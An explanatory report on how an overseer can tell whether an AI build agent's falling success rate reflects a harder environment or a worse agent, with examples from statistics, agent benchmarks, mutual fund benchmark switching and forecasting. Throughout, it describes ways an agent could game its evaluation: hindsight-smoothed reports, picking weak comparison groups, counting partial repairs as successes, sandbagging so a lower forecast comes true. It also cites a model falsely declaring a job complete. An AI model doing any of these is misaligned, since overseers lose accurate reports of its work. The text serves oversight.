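If B starts at 5%, the possibility of a switch raises it to 5.9% before the next job. A failure is twice as likely in the bad regime as in the good one, so if the job fails, B rises to about 11%. The possibility of a switch then raises it to 11.9% before the following job, and a second failure raises it to about 21%. A success after that would lower it to 17%.

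Like the CUSUM chart, the filter overreacts to clusters. Ten failures in a row raise B to 98%, even if all ten share one cause.

The 21% is a filtered probability, because it uses only the results available at the time. An analyst can later calculate a smoothed probability, which uses the whole record, and the two can differ widely. The smoothed probability that the bad regime was in force at the second failure is 7% if five successes follow and 84% if five more failures follow.

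An agent that writes its report after job 200 can therefore use smoothed probabilities to make an early change look obvious. The overseer can also wrongly blame the agent for not reporting a change at job 152 that nobody could have recognized until much later. Only the filtered probability is fair for either judgement. Even that can contain hindsight if the analyst estimated the 80%, the 60% and the 0.99 from the full record, so a strict reconstruction would re-estimate them using only the earlier jobs.

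### Too many regimes

An agent that may add a regime after every bad stretch will never seem to underperform. Adding regimes also cannot worsen the fit to past results, because a model with three regimes can always match one with two by making two of its regimes identical. In the extreme case, every job gets its own regime, with a success rate of 0% or 100%. This would fit the past perfectly but give no basis for predicting the next job's result.

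Information criteria discourage this by charging for each quantity that the analyst estimates. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) gives the two most common:

- AIC = −2 ln L + 2k
- BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed results, k is the number of estimated quantities and n is the number of observations. Lower values are better. With 200 jobs, each extra quantity costs 2 points under AIC and 5.3 under BIC. For the build agent, the comparison looks like this:

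| Account of the 200 jobs | k | −2 ln L | AIC | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One success rate throughout | 1 | 222.7 | 224.7 | 228.0 |
| Two rates, date fixed in advance | 2 | 216.5 | 220.5 | 227.1 |
| Two rates, date chosen from the results | 3 | 216.5 | 222.5 | 232.4 |

AIC is lower for the model with a change, whether the date was fixed in advance or estimated from the data. BIC is slightly lower for that model if the date was fixed in advance, but clearly higher if the date counts as a third estimated quantity.

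These criteria are less reliable for hidden regimes. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* notes that nobody has derived a theoretical justification for using them to choose the number of regimes. They also tend to favor extra regimes that compensate for other errors in the model. If the build agent's failures come in clusters and the model treats jobs as independent, an extra regime may reflect only the clustering. *Gradient boosting in Markov-switching generalized additive models for location, scale and shape* (2017) recommends treating the criteria as rough guidance.

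Analysts sometimes overrule information criteria when choosing the number of regimes. *State-dependent marginal emission factors with autoregressive components* (2026) uses a Markov-switching model to study emissions from electricity generation. AIC, BIC and a third criterion were all lowest for three regimes, but one of those regimes covered less than 1% of the period. The researchers concluded that it captured brief anomalies instead of a lasting market condition, and kept two. *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number of regimes in Hidden Markov Models?* (2023) instead starts with one regime and adds more only as long as a statistical test rejects the current model. This requires evidence for each extra regime, which suits an overseer when an agent is arguing for one. Using too few regimes is also a problem because the model may merge conditions that differ,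 as *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models* (2026) points out.

Predicting new results is a stronger test, because nobody can fit a model to jobs that haven't happened yet. Before job 201, the overseer can write down 62% and 80% as competing forecasts. Another 50 jobs will typically favour the true rate over the other by about 70 to one if it is 62%, and by about 44 to one if it is still 80%. The overseer should also write down 75.5%, the rate that applies if nothing ever changed. This forecast is harder to rule out, because 50 jobs at a true rate of 62% would typically favour 62% over 75.5% by only about nine to one.

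But a correct forecast shows only that the lower rate has lasted, and an agent could make its forecast come true by trying less hard.

### Two applications in finance

US mutual funds must name an index as their benchmark, and the index they name is sometimes a poor match for what they hold. Cheng, Yan and Yan (2023), in *De facto time-varying indices-based benchmarks for mutual fund returns*, used a Markov-switching model to estimate which of 17 stock indexes each fund really followed, treating the index as a hidden regime that could change every month. The method uses only the returns of the funds and the indexes, so it does not depend on the managers' accounts. The returns of 5,592 funds between 1998 and 2014 suggested frequent changes of index. Among the funds whose declared benchmarks the researchers could check, the estimated index matched the declared one only about 18% of the time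 before the global financial crisis and 15% afterwards.

Those figures probably exaggerate the mismatch. By the researchers' own formula, the model has 291 unknown quantities for each fund, but the longest record has only 194 monthly returns and the shortest has 18, so some of the switches are likely to be noise. Several of the indexes also overlap heavily (the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000 both follow large US companies), so a fund can "switch" between them without changing much. Earlier research that assigned each fund one fixed index found a mismatch in only about a third of funds.

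Allowing for the cash that funds hold improved the benchmark more than letting the index switch. A good benchmark should account for a fund's exposure to the overall stock market. With one fixed index per fund, 67% of funds had significant market exposure that the benchmark did not explain. Letting the index switch reduced this to 57%. Keeping the index fixed but allowing for cash reduced it to 7%, and doing both gave 9%. Likewise, if an agent's baseline leaves out something simple, such as a change in the mix of jobs, an overseer could mistake the effects for a series of new regimes.

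The test on later data is more encouraging. Cheng and colleagues ranked funds by their performance from 1999 to 2002, then examined their performance from 2003 to 2006. With the switching, cash-adjusted benchmarks, the share of funds that performed significantly well was 17 percentage points higher in the top quarter than in the bottom quarter, compared with 7 points higher when the S&P 500 was the benchmark for every fund. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of switching and the cash adjustment, but overfitting alone would be unlikely to improve predictions for years the model had not used.

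*Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system that measures the market regime independently of its agents. Three language-model agents propose portfolios of 13 cryptocurrencies, and each gives an opinion on whether the market is rising, falling or volatile. The system calculates a separate score from prices by dividing the market's 30-day return by the standard deviation of its daily returns and compressing the result to between −1 and 1. A score above 0.30 counts as a rising market and one below −0.30 as a falling market. The researchers fixed these thresholds before the test period.

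The score helps determine how much influence each agent has, and an agent can't change it by announcing a falling market after a loss. The agents' opinions still matter a little, because the system gives its leading agent extra weight when they agree. The score is a fixed formula, not a Markov-switching model, so the system can't add regimes as it goes along.

Adjusting the agents' influence by regime improved simulated trading only slightly. Over 1,037 days, the system had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 1.51, and removing the adjustment lowered it by 0.022. The simulation covered one market, with no live trading.

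A regime measured this way is more useful for judging performance. The system's Sharpe ratio was 2.55 in rising markets and 0.63 in falling ones. Most of that decline came from the market, since a portfolio holding equal amounts of all 13 cryptocurrencies scored 2.26 and 0.50 respectively. Without this comparison, the decline might look like a collapse in skill.

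## Separating a harder environment from a worse agent

To find out why performance fell, the overseer has to change either the agent or the environment while holding the other still.

### The crossed comparison

The overseer needs a frozen reference, in this case a copy of the build agent as it was during its first 150 jobs. The overseer also needs a saved copy of the old environment, including the packages and the registry's old interface. Both agents then attempt the same jobs in both environments (statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design). Suppose the success rates are:

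| | Old environment | New environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen reference | 80% | 74% |
| Current agent | 68% | 62% |

The new environment lowers each agent's score by 6 points, and the current agent scores 12 points below the reference in each environment. Together these differences account for the whole fall from 80% to 62%. The registry change did make builds harder, as the agent reported, but it explains only a third of the drop. The justified baseline is 74%, the score the agent would still reach if it had not got worse.

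The two effects may not simply add up. If the current agent scored 76% in the old environment and 62% in the new one, the change would lower its score by 14 points but the reference's by only 6. The extra 8 points come from the combination of the current agent and the new environment, and the agent might blame them on the registry. But the reference shows that the build agent used to cope with the new registry better than it does now, so the baseline should still be 74%.

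The frozen reference's score in the new environment is the only one of the four cells that sets the baseline. Its score in the old environment checks the method. If that score no longer reaches about 80%, the saved environment is incomplete or the reference has changed. A reference that runs on a commercial model is frozen only if the provider guarantees a fixed version. The overseer should choose the jobs and remove any notes the current agent kept on them, since those notes would inflate the current agent's score.

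### How many runs it takes

A gap of 6 points is small compared with the noise in pass-or-fail results. For two groups of independent runs, the standard formula for the number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 80% and 74%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3524 / 0.0036, or about 770 runs per cell. With only 50 runs per cell, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 16 points, so the overseer couldn't distinguish a 6-point loss from no loss or from a 20-point loss.

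The agent's share is easier to measure because it is larger. About 230 runs per cell would be enough to distinguish 74% from 62% in the new environment. The overseer can therefore reject 62% as the new baseline well before knowing exactly how much harder the environment has become. It would take about 1,760 runs in each of the four cells to find out whether the change hurts the current agent 6 points more than the reference.

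Comparing results job by job can reduce these numbers. Suppose 8% of jobs succeed in the old environment and fail in the new one, 2% do the reverse, and the rest come out the same. Running about 220 jobs once in each environment would then be enough to detect the 6-point gap. The reduction is smaller if the agent often gets different results on identical attempts, because many of the differences between environments will then be unrelated to the registry. Repeating a small set of jobs many times is a poor substitute for running more jobs, since it measures the effect on those jobs precisely but reveals little about others.

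### Checking individual failures

The overseer can also test the agent's explanation one build at a time. If a repair fails with the new registry but passes in the saved old environment, the environmental change contributed to the failure. If it fails in both, the repair was probably bad. The overseer can also rebuild the 120 successful repairs from the first 150 jobs, unaltered, in the new environment, without running a model. This second test probably overstates the harm, because an agent starting afresh might adapt its repair to the new interface.

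Software developers face a similar problem when a server automatically builds and tests their proposed code changes, because a build can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. For *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026) collected 77,354 build failures from seven Apache Software Foundation projects. In 13% of cases, a developer later left a comment containing a word such as "unrelated". But when two researchers examined the logs and comments for a random sample of 2,510 failures, they classified 1,179 (47%) as unrelated to the patch.

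Blaming the environment is therefore often reasonable. Among 371 unrelated failures studied more closely, 19.7% involved outside dependencies, such as code libraries or package registries, that had changed, become unavailable or behaved unexpectedly. In another 20%, the failing tests had nothing to do with the patch, and in 17% nobody could reproduce the failure. In the largest group, 34.9%, the developer gave no reason. These classifications rely partly on developers' comments, and a developer who wants to merge a patch has an incentive to call a failure unrelated.

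The investigation also takes time, with a median of at least four hours between the failure notice and the comment calling the failure unrelated, although this includes time when nobody was working on it. Huang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict which failures were unrelated. Useful clues included a long delay between submitting the patch and building it, and error messages that matched those of recent failures. Matching error messages would also help the build agent's overseer, because an error that appears in other people's builds is evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

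Depending on the project, the best models were right about 70% to 88% of the failures they labelled unrelated to the patch, and they found 30% to 100% of all unrelated failures. Since the patch had caused up to three in ten of the failures they would excuse, such a model is better suited to choosing which failures to rerun than to excusing them automatically.

### A real change need not excuse failure

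The crossed comparison can make the environment look harder than it is. If the frozen reference fails to adapt to a manageable change, the overseer will attribute its failures to a harder environment. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, agents lost many points to changes that left every task solvable, which suggests that this error could be large.

Their method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), starts with a task that the model GPT-5.5 has solved. A language model reads the successful attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, such as which tools were installed or how a command behaved. AGNI then alters the environment so that one of these assumptions no longer holds. It keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution passes, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts. It also checks that the successful attempts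 dealt with the change, and rejects tasks if any attempt involved trying to cheat the grader.

This produces three variants of each task:

- *Base:* the original instructions and environment.
- *Novel:* the original instructions in the altered environment.
- *Disclosed:* the altered environment, with instructions that state what changed but not how to handle it.

If P is an agent's success rate on a variant, then:

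- adaptation gap = P(base) − P(novel)
- recovery by disclosure = [P(disclosed) − P(novel)] / adaptation gap

The table gives the results on the easiest of the three task sets, which comes from a collection called Endless Terminals:

| Model | Base | Novel | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
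| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

Skill at the original tasks doesn't reliably predict how well an agent adapts. GPT-5.4-mini started 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and finished 12 points behind. The environmental change would therefore appear about twice as damaging with GPT-5.4-mini as the frozen reference as it would with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

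Disclosing the changes to agents recovered between 59.2% and 82.1% of the gap, depending on the model. According to a GPT-5.5-based judge, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized that something was different in about 80% of attempts, so the recovery doesn't mean that agents simply missed the changes. GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1%.

One task closely resembles the build agent's situation. The agent had to repair Python's package installer after AGNI added a setting that stopped it from searching the package index. In one attempt, GPT-OSS-120B inspected the configuration, removed the setting and successfully installed a package. In another, the same model blamed an incompatible version of Python without checking, and declared the job complete while installation was still broken. The environment had changed, but the change didn't excuse the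 second attempt's failure, and the model also misidentified what had changed.

Training can reduce the shortfall too. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks that included altered environments. In equally hard environments, it solved 29.5% of unfamiliar altered tasks, compared with 11.1% for a version trained only on ordinary tasks. It also did slightly better on ordinary tasks.

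The build agent's overseer can use the disclosed variant by telling the frozen reference about the registry's new interface. If the reference's success rate then rises from 74% to 78%, 4 of the 6 lost points came from its failure to work out the change, and only the other 2 might reflect harder builds. The overseer shouldn't apply AGNI's recovery rates directly to builds, because AGNI discards any change that GPT-5.5 never overcomes and so can't show how often real changes make jobs impossible.

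### Failures that agents can fix but don't report

AGNI's agents work on each task as it happens and can read the error messages. Many automated systems run ordinary code that an agent wrote earlier, and the agent returns only if something calls it back. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether such code reports its own failures. Agents wrote and improved programs for two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo), a survival game (Craftax), a simulated web service that adds and removes servers as demand changes, and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report. For some programs, the agent was told to include checks on whatever the program's rules relied on.

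The researchers froze the finished programs and altered their environments, leaving out changes that made the task impossible. They counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance. As a comparison, they built a general monitor that learned the normal range of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raised an alarm when a run left that range. The results for programs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were:

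| Setting | Failures missed by the program's own checks | Failures missed by the general monitor | Alarms from the general monitor when an altered program still worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest | 52% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 55% | 18% | 58% |
| Web service | 64% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 89% | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are rough, since Craftax produced only eight failures and a handful of changes caused most of the failures in Seaquest. But one Seaquest program shows how a check can miss a total collapse. The program had to rescue divers with a submarine, and it checked that the number on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and rescues fell to zero without triggering an alarm.

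When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired most of the failures that had raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the web service and all 55 in AppWorld. Repaired Seaquest programs kept 81% of their original performance, up from 5% before the repair. An overseer who had accepted the drop would have set the baseline far below what the same agent could achieve. A failed repair is weaker evidence that the environment has become harder. Two of the open models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, rarely repaired their web-service programs, although Codex repaired all of its own.

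Codex could also recognize changes afterwards from unlabelled records of its programs' runs. It identified a changed environment in all 120 episodes from failing Seaquest programs and on all 24 failing AppWorld days, with no false positives among the unchanged records. Three open models recognized the change on only 62%, 50% and 10% of the failing AppWorld days.

But Codex also detected a change in 91% of Seaquest episodes where the change was harmless. When asked separately whether the program was failing, it answered yes for 94% of the failing episodes and 9% of the harmless ones. Convincing evidence that the registry changed is therefore only weak evidence that the change lowered the build agent's success rate. The general monitor has the same weakness. In every game and in the web service, it raised alarms for most of the changed programs that still worked. A much simpler rule raised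 an alarm when a program's success count fell below half its usual level. It missed only 7% to 9% of failures in Seaquest, Kangaroo and the web service, and raised false alarms for at most 11% of the working programs.

An agent's silence about a change is also poor evidence of a motive to hide it. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that only a broken check would call the agent back. With new programs, the share of failures that Codex's checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. The standard Seaquest instructions hadn't mentioned deployment. The added paragraph did little for the open models, whose checks still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld.

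### When replay is impossible

If nobody saved the old environment or a copy of the earlier agent, the overseer can compare the agent with others that went through the same change. Suppose other teams' build agents fell from 78% to 72% over the same dates. Subtracting their 6-point loss from the build agent's 18-point loss leaves 12 points that the registry doesn't explain. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

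This comparison assumes that the other agents' success rates would have stayed level without the registry change, or at least moved in parallel with the build agent's. That would be wrong if the other teams also took on harder projects that month. A less obvious problem arises if all the teams use the same commercial model. If its provider quietly makes it worse, every agent's success rate falls and the environment seems to have become harder.

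The comparison also assumes that the change affected all the agents about equally, so the other agents should depend on the registry to a similar degree. Even then, the same increase in difficulty lowers success rates by different amounts depending on where they start. Under the exam formula introduced earlier, an increase that lowers an 80% success rate to 74% would lower 95% to 93% and 50% to 42%. When agents start from very different levels, the overseer should compare changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, instead of percentage points.

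The assumption of equal effects fails badly in the AGNI results, where the same alterations lowered the seven models' scores by between 15 and 49 points. GPT-5.4-mini lost 32.6 points, while the other six lost an average of about 30. That comparison would attribute nearly all of its decline to the environment. Yet every task was still solvable, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost less than half as much as GPT-5.4-mini. When most agents fail to adapt, comparing one with the average makes their shared failure look like an effect of the environment.

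The agents that coped best are a better guide to what a competent agent can achieve than the average is. But the overseer should name the comparison group before seeing the results. Otherwise, the best performer may only have been lucky, and an agent that chooses its own comparison group can pick agents that did badly.

### When nobody has marked the results

Both kinds of comparison require knowing which jobs succeeded. Build agents have tests for this, but in other work the outcome may not be known for months, or ever. Researchers have developed ways to estimate a loss of performance without known outcomes, mostly for models that make predictions from data. Nobody seems to have tried them on baseline revisions by agents.

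Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement as a substitute for known outcomes. Their method, D3M, trains the last layer of a classifier to represent a range of plausible answers instead of a single one. It then works as follows:

1. On a batch of familiar data, draw many alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's main predictions.
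2. Repeat this for many familiar batches to establish the usual range.
3. Do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if its disagreement is higher than, say, 90% of the usual values.

The alternatives should mostly agree after a harmless change in the data and disagree after a harmful one. On images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals, where the classifier was known to have deteriorated, D3M detected this 89% of the time from 10 images and 99% from 50. It also kept false alarms low on hospital records that changed over several years without reducing the classifier's accuracy much. Results from small samples can be unreliable, however. On heart-disease data, D3M detected 69% of deteriorations from 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between repeated experiments.

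D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change, and disagreement can't reveal an error that all the alternatives share. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows why the cause matters even for estimating the size of the performance loss. Its example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may be losing interest, or a fault may have stopped the system from matching subscribers with their activity, so that it filled in zeros. The data can look the same in both cases, but more subscribers are likely to leave only in the first.

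The researchers compared two existing ways of estimating the model's current performance. One assumes that the customers changed, and the other that only the records did. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

| What really changed | Assume no loss of performance | Assume the customers changed | Assume the records changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
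| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, or when both things had changed, its estimate was worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same. Likewise, an overseer who accepts the wrong explanation can end up with a worse baseline than one who ignores the change.

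Counterfactual model testing allows for both explanations. It starts with older cases whose outcomes are known and uses the system's logs, such as a flag for each failed match, to find which recording steps changed. It reproduces those faults in the old cases, then gives more weight to cases that resemble current customers, judged only by data the faults didn't affect. Running the model on these adjusted cases estimates its current performance. Running it again with one fault removed estimates how much performance repairing that fault would recover. Similarly, the build agent's overseer could replay old jobs with only the registry change, then with only the harness update.

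In experiments with simulated faults, this usually gave the most accurate estimates. When the subscriber model had missing data, the average error in F1 was 0.068, compared with 0.112 for assuming no loss. But the main experiments assumed that every fault had been correctly identified, and errors grew when some were missed. In a 12-week illustration, one conspicuous fault affected many customers' records, but repairing it would have recovered little performance. The method also missed a sharp fall that the researchers could not explain in week 8, when the rate at which customers left nearly doubled.

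## How fund managers, organisations and forecasters revise their own benchmarks

Rerunning jobs can show how much harder the registry made builds, but not whether the agent would have mentioned it after a good week. Human choices of this kind are better documented, especially in mutual funds, which must publish their benchmarks.

### Funds that replace their index

The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires every mutual fund to name at least one broad market index in its prospectus, the document that describes the fund to investors. The fund must show its returns over one, five and ten years next to those of the index. It can change the index with little justification and then compare its returns from before the change with the new index.

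Suppose a fund gained 40% over five years while its index gained 45%. If the fund switches to an index that gained 38%, its next prospectus can show it 2 points ahead instead of 5 points behind. Mullally and Rossi (2025) studied such switches in *Moving the Goalposts?*, using benchmarks they collected by hand from prospectuses. They add in a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, that a fund has to disclose the old index for only one year after the change.

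The sample covered 2,870 funds from 2006 to 2018. Of these, 1,050 changed their benchmarks at least once, typically twice. Changes were still unusual in any given year, occurring in 6.85% of the yearly observations (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

Mullally and Rossi tested whether the changes flattered the funds by comparing the past returns of each added index with those of indexes the fund already used or could have chosen. The first two rows below come from their 2022 working paper. The other two come from a 2021 draft that Swedroe summarises in *How funds change benchmarks to flatter their performance* (2022).

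| Difference in past returns, in percentage points | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added index, compared with the fund's existing indexes | −0.83 | −2.39 | −4.81 |
| Added index, compared with the index that best fits the fund | | −5.56 | |
| Added index of a poorly fitting style, compared with the best-fitting style | −1.39 | −6.51 | −8.83 |
| Dropped index, compared with the indexes the fund kept | | +1.53 | +7.08 |

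The figures changed between drafts (the 2021 draft put the ten-year gap in the first row at 6.12 points), but they still showed that funds added indexes that had done badly and dropped ones that had done well.

The first row alone doesn't prove much, because an honest correction can also make a fund look better. A fund that buys cheap, unfashionable companies may have named a general index by mistake, and if those companies have had a bad decade, a more suitable index will have lower past returns. The second row addresses this objection by showing that the added indexes did worse even than the ones that best fitted the funds. In the 2021 draft, 454 of 766 additions (59%) differed in style from the best-fitting index.

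Funds were more likely to make these changes if they charged high fees, sold through brokers, had performed poorly or were losing investors' money. In the five years after a change, they attracted $70 million more than funds that kept their benchmarks. Funds choose whether to change, so the new index may not account for all of that difference. But the funds that changed continued to underperform their peers, which makes it less plausible that the old index had understated their skill.

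Some changes have innocent reasons. A fund may have a new strategy or, as Investment Advisor (2022) reports, may want to pay a lower index licensing fee. Saving on fees could explain many individual changes, but it probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, because there is no obvious reason it would lead funds to indexes with worse past returns.

Mullally and Rossi suggest that regulators let funds compare past returns only with the benchmark they named at the time. A fund could still change its benchmark for future returns. Under this rule, the build agent's 31 successes out of 50 would be measured against the 80% baseline, and a 62% baseline could apply from job 201 at the earliest. The rule's advantage is that nobody needs to work out why the fund, or the agent, wants the change.

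### Benchmarks that never fitted

A benchmark can also make a fund look better than it should from the start. *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry* (Sensoy, 2009) found that almost one-third of actively managed, diversified US stock funds named an index that did not match their style, meaning the size of the companies they buy and whether they prefer cheap "value" companies or fast-growing ones. Investors put more money into funds that beat their declared index, even after Sensoy accounted for performance measures that fitted the funds better.

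Swedroe also describes a study by Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2022), which compared the holdings of 1,745 funds between 1991 and 2015 with those of several indexes to find each fund's closest match. Among funds whose declared index had little in common with the closest match, the average fund beat its declared index by 0.17 percentage points a year but trailed the closest match by 1.26. The declared indexes were easier to beat because they were generally less risky and had earned less. When a declared index made a fund's performance look 1 point better than it was, the fund attracted as much new money as it would have from a real improvement of 0.54 points. If investors can be misled this way when the holdings are public, an overseer should check an agent's first proposed baseline as carefully as any later revision.

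Other evidence suggests that many benchmark changes are corrections. Basilico (2024) describes research finding that funds with mismatched benchmarks held 45% of assets in 2008 but 27% in 2020. The decline came mainly from specialised funds that changed their benchmarks to match their style, partly because of investor pressure and competition. This period overlaps with Mullally and Rossi's sample. An overseer who treated every change as manipulation would have punished many funds for fixing a real problem.

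### Managers who rank their goals differently

Fund managers have an obvious financial reason to choose an easy benchmark, but people may also lower their standards to protect their image of themselves. An older theory of organisations, from Richard Cyert and James March, holds that managers respond to results below target by looking for a solution. In *Self-Enhancement and Learning from Performance Feedback* (2012), Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia argue that poor results can also threaten managers' view of themselves as competent. Managers may then reinterpret the results as satisfactory, for example by:

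- giving priority to another goal on which they did better
- choosing a weaker organisation for comparison
- describing the goal so broadly that more results count as success
- imagining a worse outcome that they avoided

A build agent could do the same by emphasising how quickly it works, comparing itself with weaker agents, counting partial repairs as successes, or reporting that most agents would have done worse with the new registry. On Jordan and Audia's account, managers who reinterpret their results as satisfactory have less reason to look for the problem or change what they are doing.

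Audia and Brion (2006), in *Reluctant to change*, had already tested part of this idea. They asked 89 students to imagine running a radio station, and described two measures of its performance. The more important was its share of all listeners, and the less important was how long its listeners stayed tuned in. Each measure had either risen or fallen well away from an acceptable level over four years. The students then decided how much of the station's programming to change:

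| Share of listeners | Listening time | Average share of programming changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | 56.2% |
| Low | High | 38.2% |
| High | Low | 30.8% |
| High | High | 21.0% |

With a low share, good listening time reduced the planned changes by 18 points. With a high share, it reduced them by 10 points, a reduction that was not statistically significant. Audia and Brion conclude that people gave weight to the less important measure only when it made their performance look better. The evidence for "only" is weak, because the standard test found no significant difference between the 18-point and 10-point effects. Audia and Brion reply that this test often misses patterns of the kind they predicted, but with 21 to 24 students in each group, the experiment is too small to establish whether the two effects differ.

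They also asked which measure mattered more in the students' own assessments. The instructions had called share of listeners the most critical measure. Among students with a low share and high listening time, 71% gave listening time more importance than the instructions had, compared with 50% of the other students. If the other students show what this group would have done without a motive to look better, about 50 of every 71 such changes would have happened anyway, and an overseer who attributed all 71 to that motive would be wrong about most of them.

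Self-image did seem to matter. Several days earlier, the students had compared themselves with their peers on 42 traits. When the station's share was low, good listening time reduced the planned changes by 25 points among students who rated themselves highly and by 8 points among the rest. Each group had only 9 to 12 students, so these results are suggestive at best.

Audia and Brion then looked for the same pattern in eight US hard disk drive makers, using 88 yearly observations up to 1999. They treated revenue growth as a more important measure than profitability, and compared each with the firm's previous year. When revenue growth had worsened, firms with improved profitability introduced about 30% fewer new products than firms whose profitability had also worsened. (The paper gives 35% because it subtracts two multipliers when it should divide one by the other.) When revenue growth had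 improved, profitability made no significant difference.

A broader sample of 26 organisations gave similar results. But profitable firms may have had good reasons to keep their existing products. The researchers also had to infer which measure executives cared about most, mainly from industry accounts and a modest correlation between revenue growth and share prices.

Organisations can also manipulate their choice of comparison group. Audia and Brion cite research by Porac, Wade and Pollock (1999) on how company boards justify chief executives' pay. Boards usually compared their company with others in the same industry. When the company did badly or the executive's pay was high, they more often looked outside the industry, and tended to pick companies that had performed worse.

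In *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance*, Audia, Brion and Greve (2015) examined motive by putting some participants in a frame of mind that favoured looking good and others in one that favoured accuracy. The first group was more likely to choose comparison organisations that were weaker and less similar to its own. IESE Insight reports, however, that the researchers think most managers still aim mainly for an accurate assessment.

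### Experts whose forecasts failed

Forecasters set themselves a different kind of benchmark, because a forecast commits them to an outcome. For *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics about their failed forecasts, and many replied that they had almost been right. Someone who had expected Canada to break up, for instance, could point out that Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence failed by about one percentage point. Experts who preferred simple, settled explanations were especially likely to use this defence.

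Another study in the same paper found that experts tended to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently when this would have undermined their theories. They therefore judged near misses partly by whether these supported their theories.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock lists other defences. Experts said the conditions attached to a forecast had never been met, that an outside shock had intervened, or that the predicted event was merely late. Some replied that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast, that an unlikely event had simply happened, or that they had made "the right mistake" by guarding against the worse danger. The build agent's registry story is an outside-shock defence.

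Tetlock also checked whether the experts changed their minds. Before the outcome, they said how likely it would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her own view, which gives an event a 90% chance, while the rival view gives it 30%. If the event doesn't happen, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, lowers her confidence to 36%:

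(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.36

If she says afterwards that her view had implied only a 50% chance, her confidence falls no further than 74%. She is judging the same outcome against a revised forecast.

On average, experts whose forecasts had failed changed their minds by less than their own earlier probabilities required, and the more they relied on such defences, the less they changed their minds. This doesn't prove that the defences were excuses, because an expert with good evidence that the vote could easily have gone the other way should say so and keep more of her confidence. Since the experts had written down their probabilities beforehand, Tetlock could see how much of the confidence they kept depended on reasons that appeared only after the failure.

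### Four signs and their innocent explanations

In these cases, benchmark revisions tended to come after a failure, make performance look better, apply to existing results, and benefit the people who made them. The build agent's request has all four features. An honest request after a real registry change would have them too, so an overseer can't tell the two apart by counting features.

**Timing after failure** is the weakest of them. Funds with poor results were more likely to change their benchmarks, but bad results are also a sensible reason to look for a problem. If honest agents investigate only after a bad run, their requests will come at the same point as those of agents making excuses. It is more useful to know when the agent first had the evidence. If the registry announced its new interface 30 jobs before the change and the agent read the notice then, it would be suspicious for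 the agent to raise the issue only after it had failed. A warning before the failures would count in the agent's favour, because the later results couldn't have influenced the warning.

**One-sided direction** is stronger evidence, but it only shows over several revisions. If honest revisions were equally likely to raise or lower the baseline, five reductions in a row would happen about 3% of the time. However, software environments may mostly get harder as packages age or disappear. If 80% of honest revisions lowered the baseline, the same run would happen 33% of the time. The overseer should therefore look for times when outside evidence shows that jobs became easier, and check whether the agent proposed a higher baseline.

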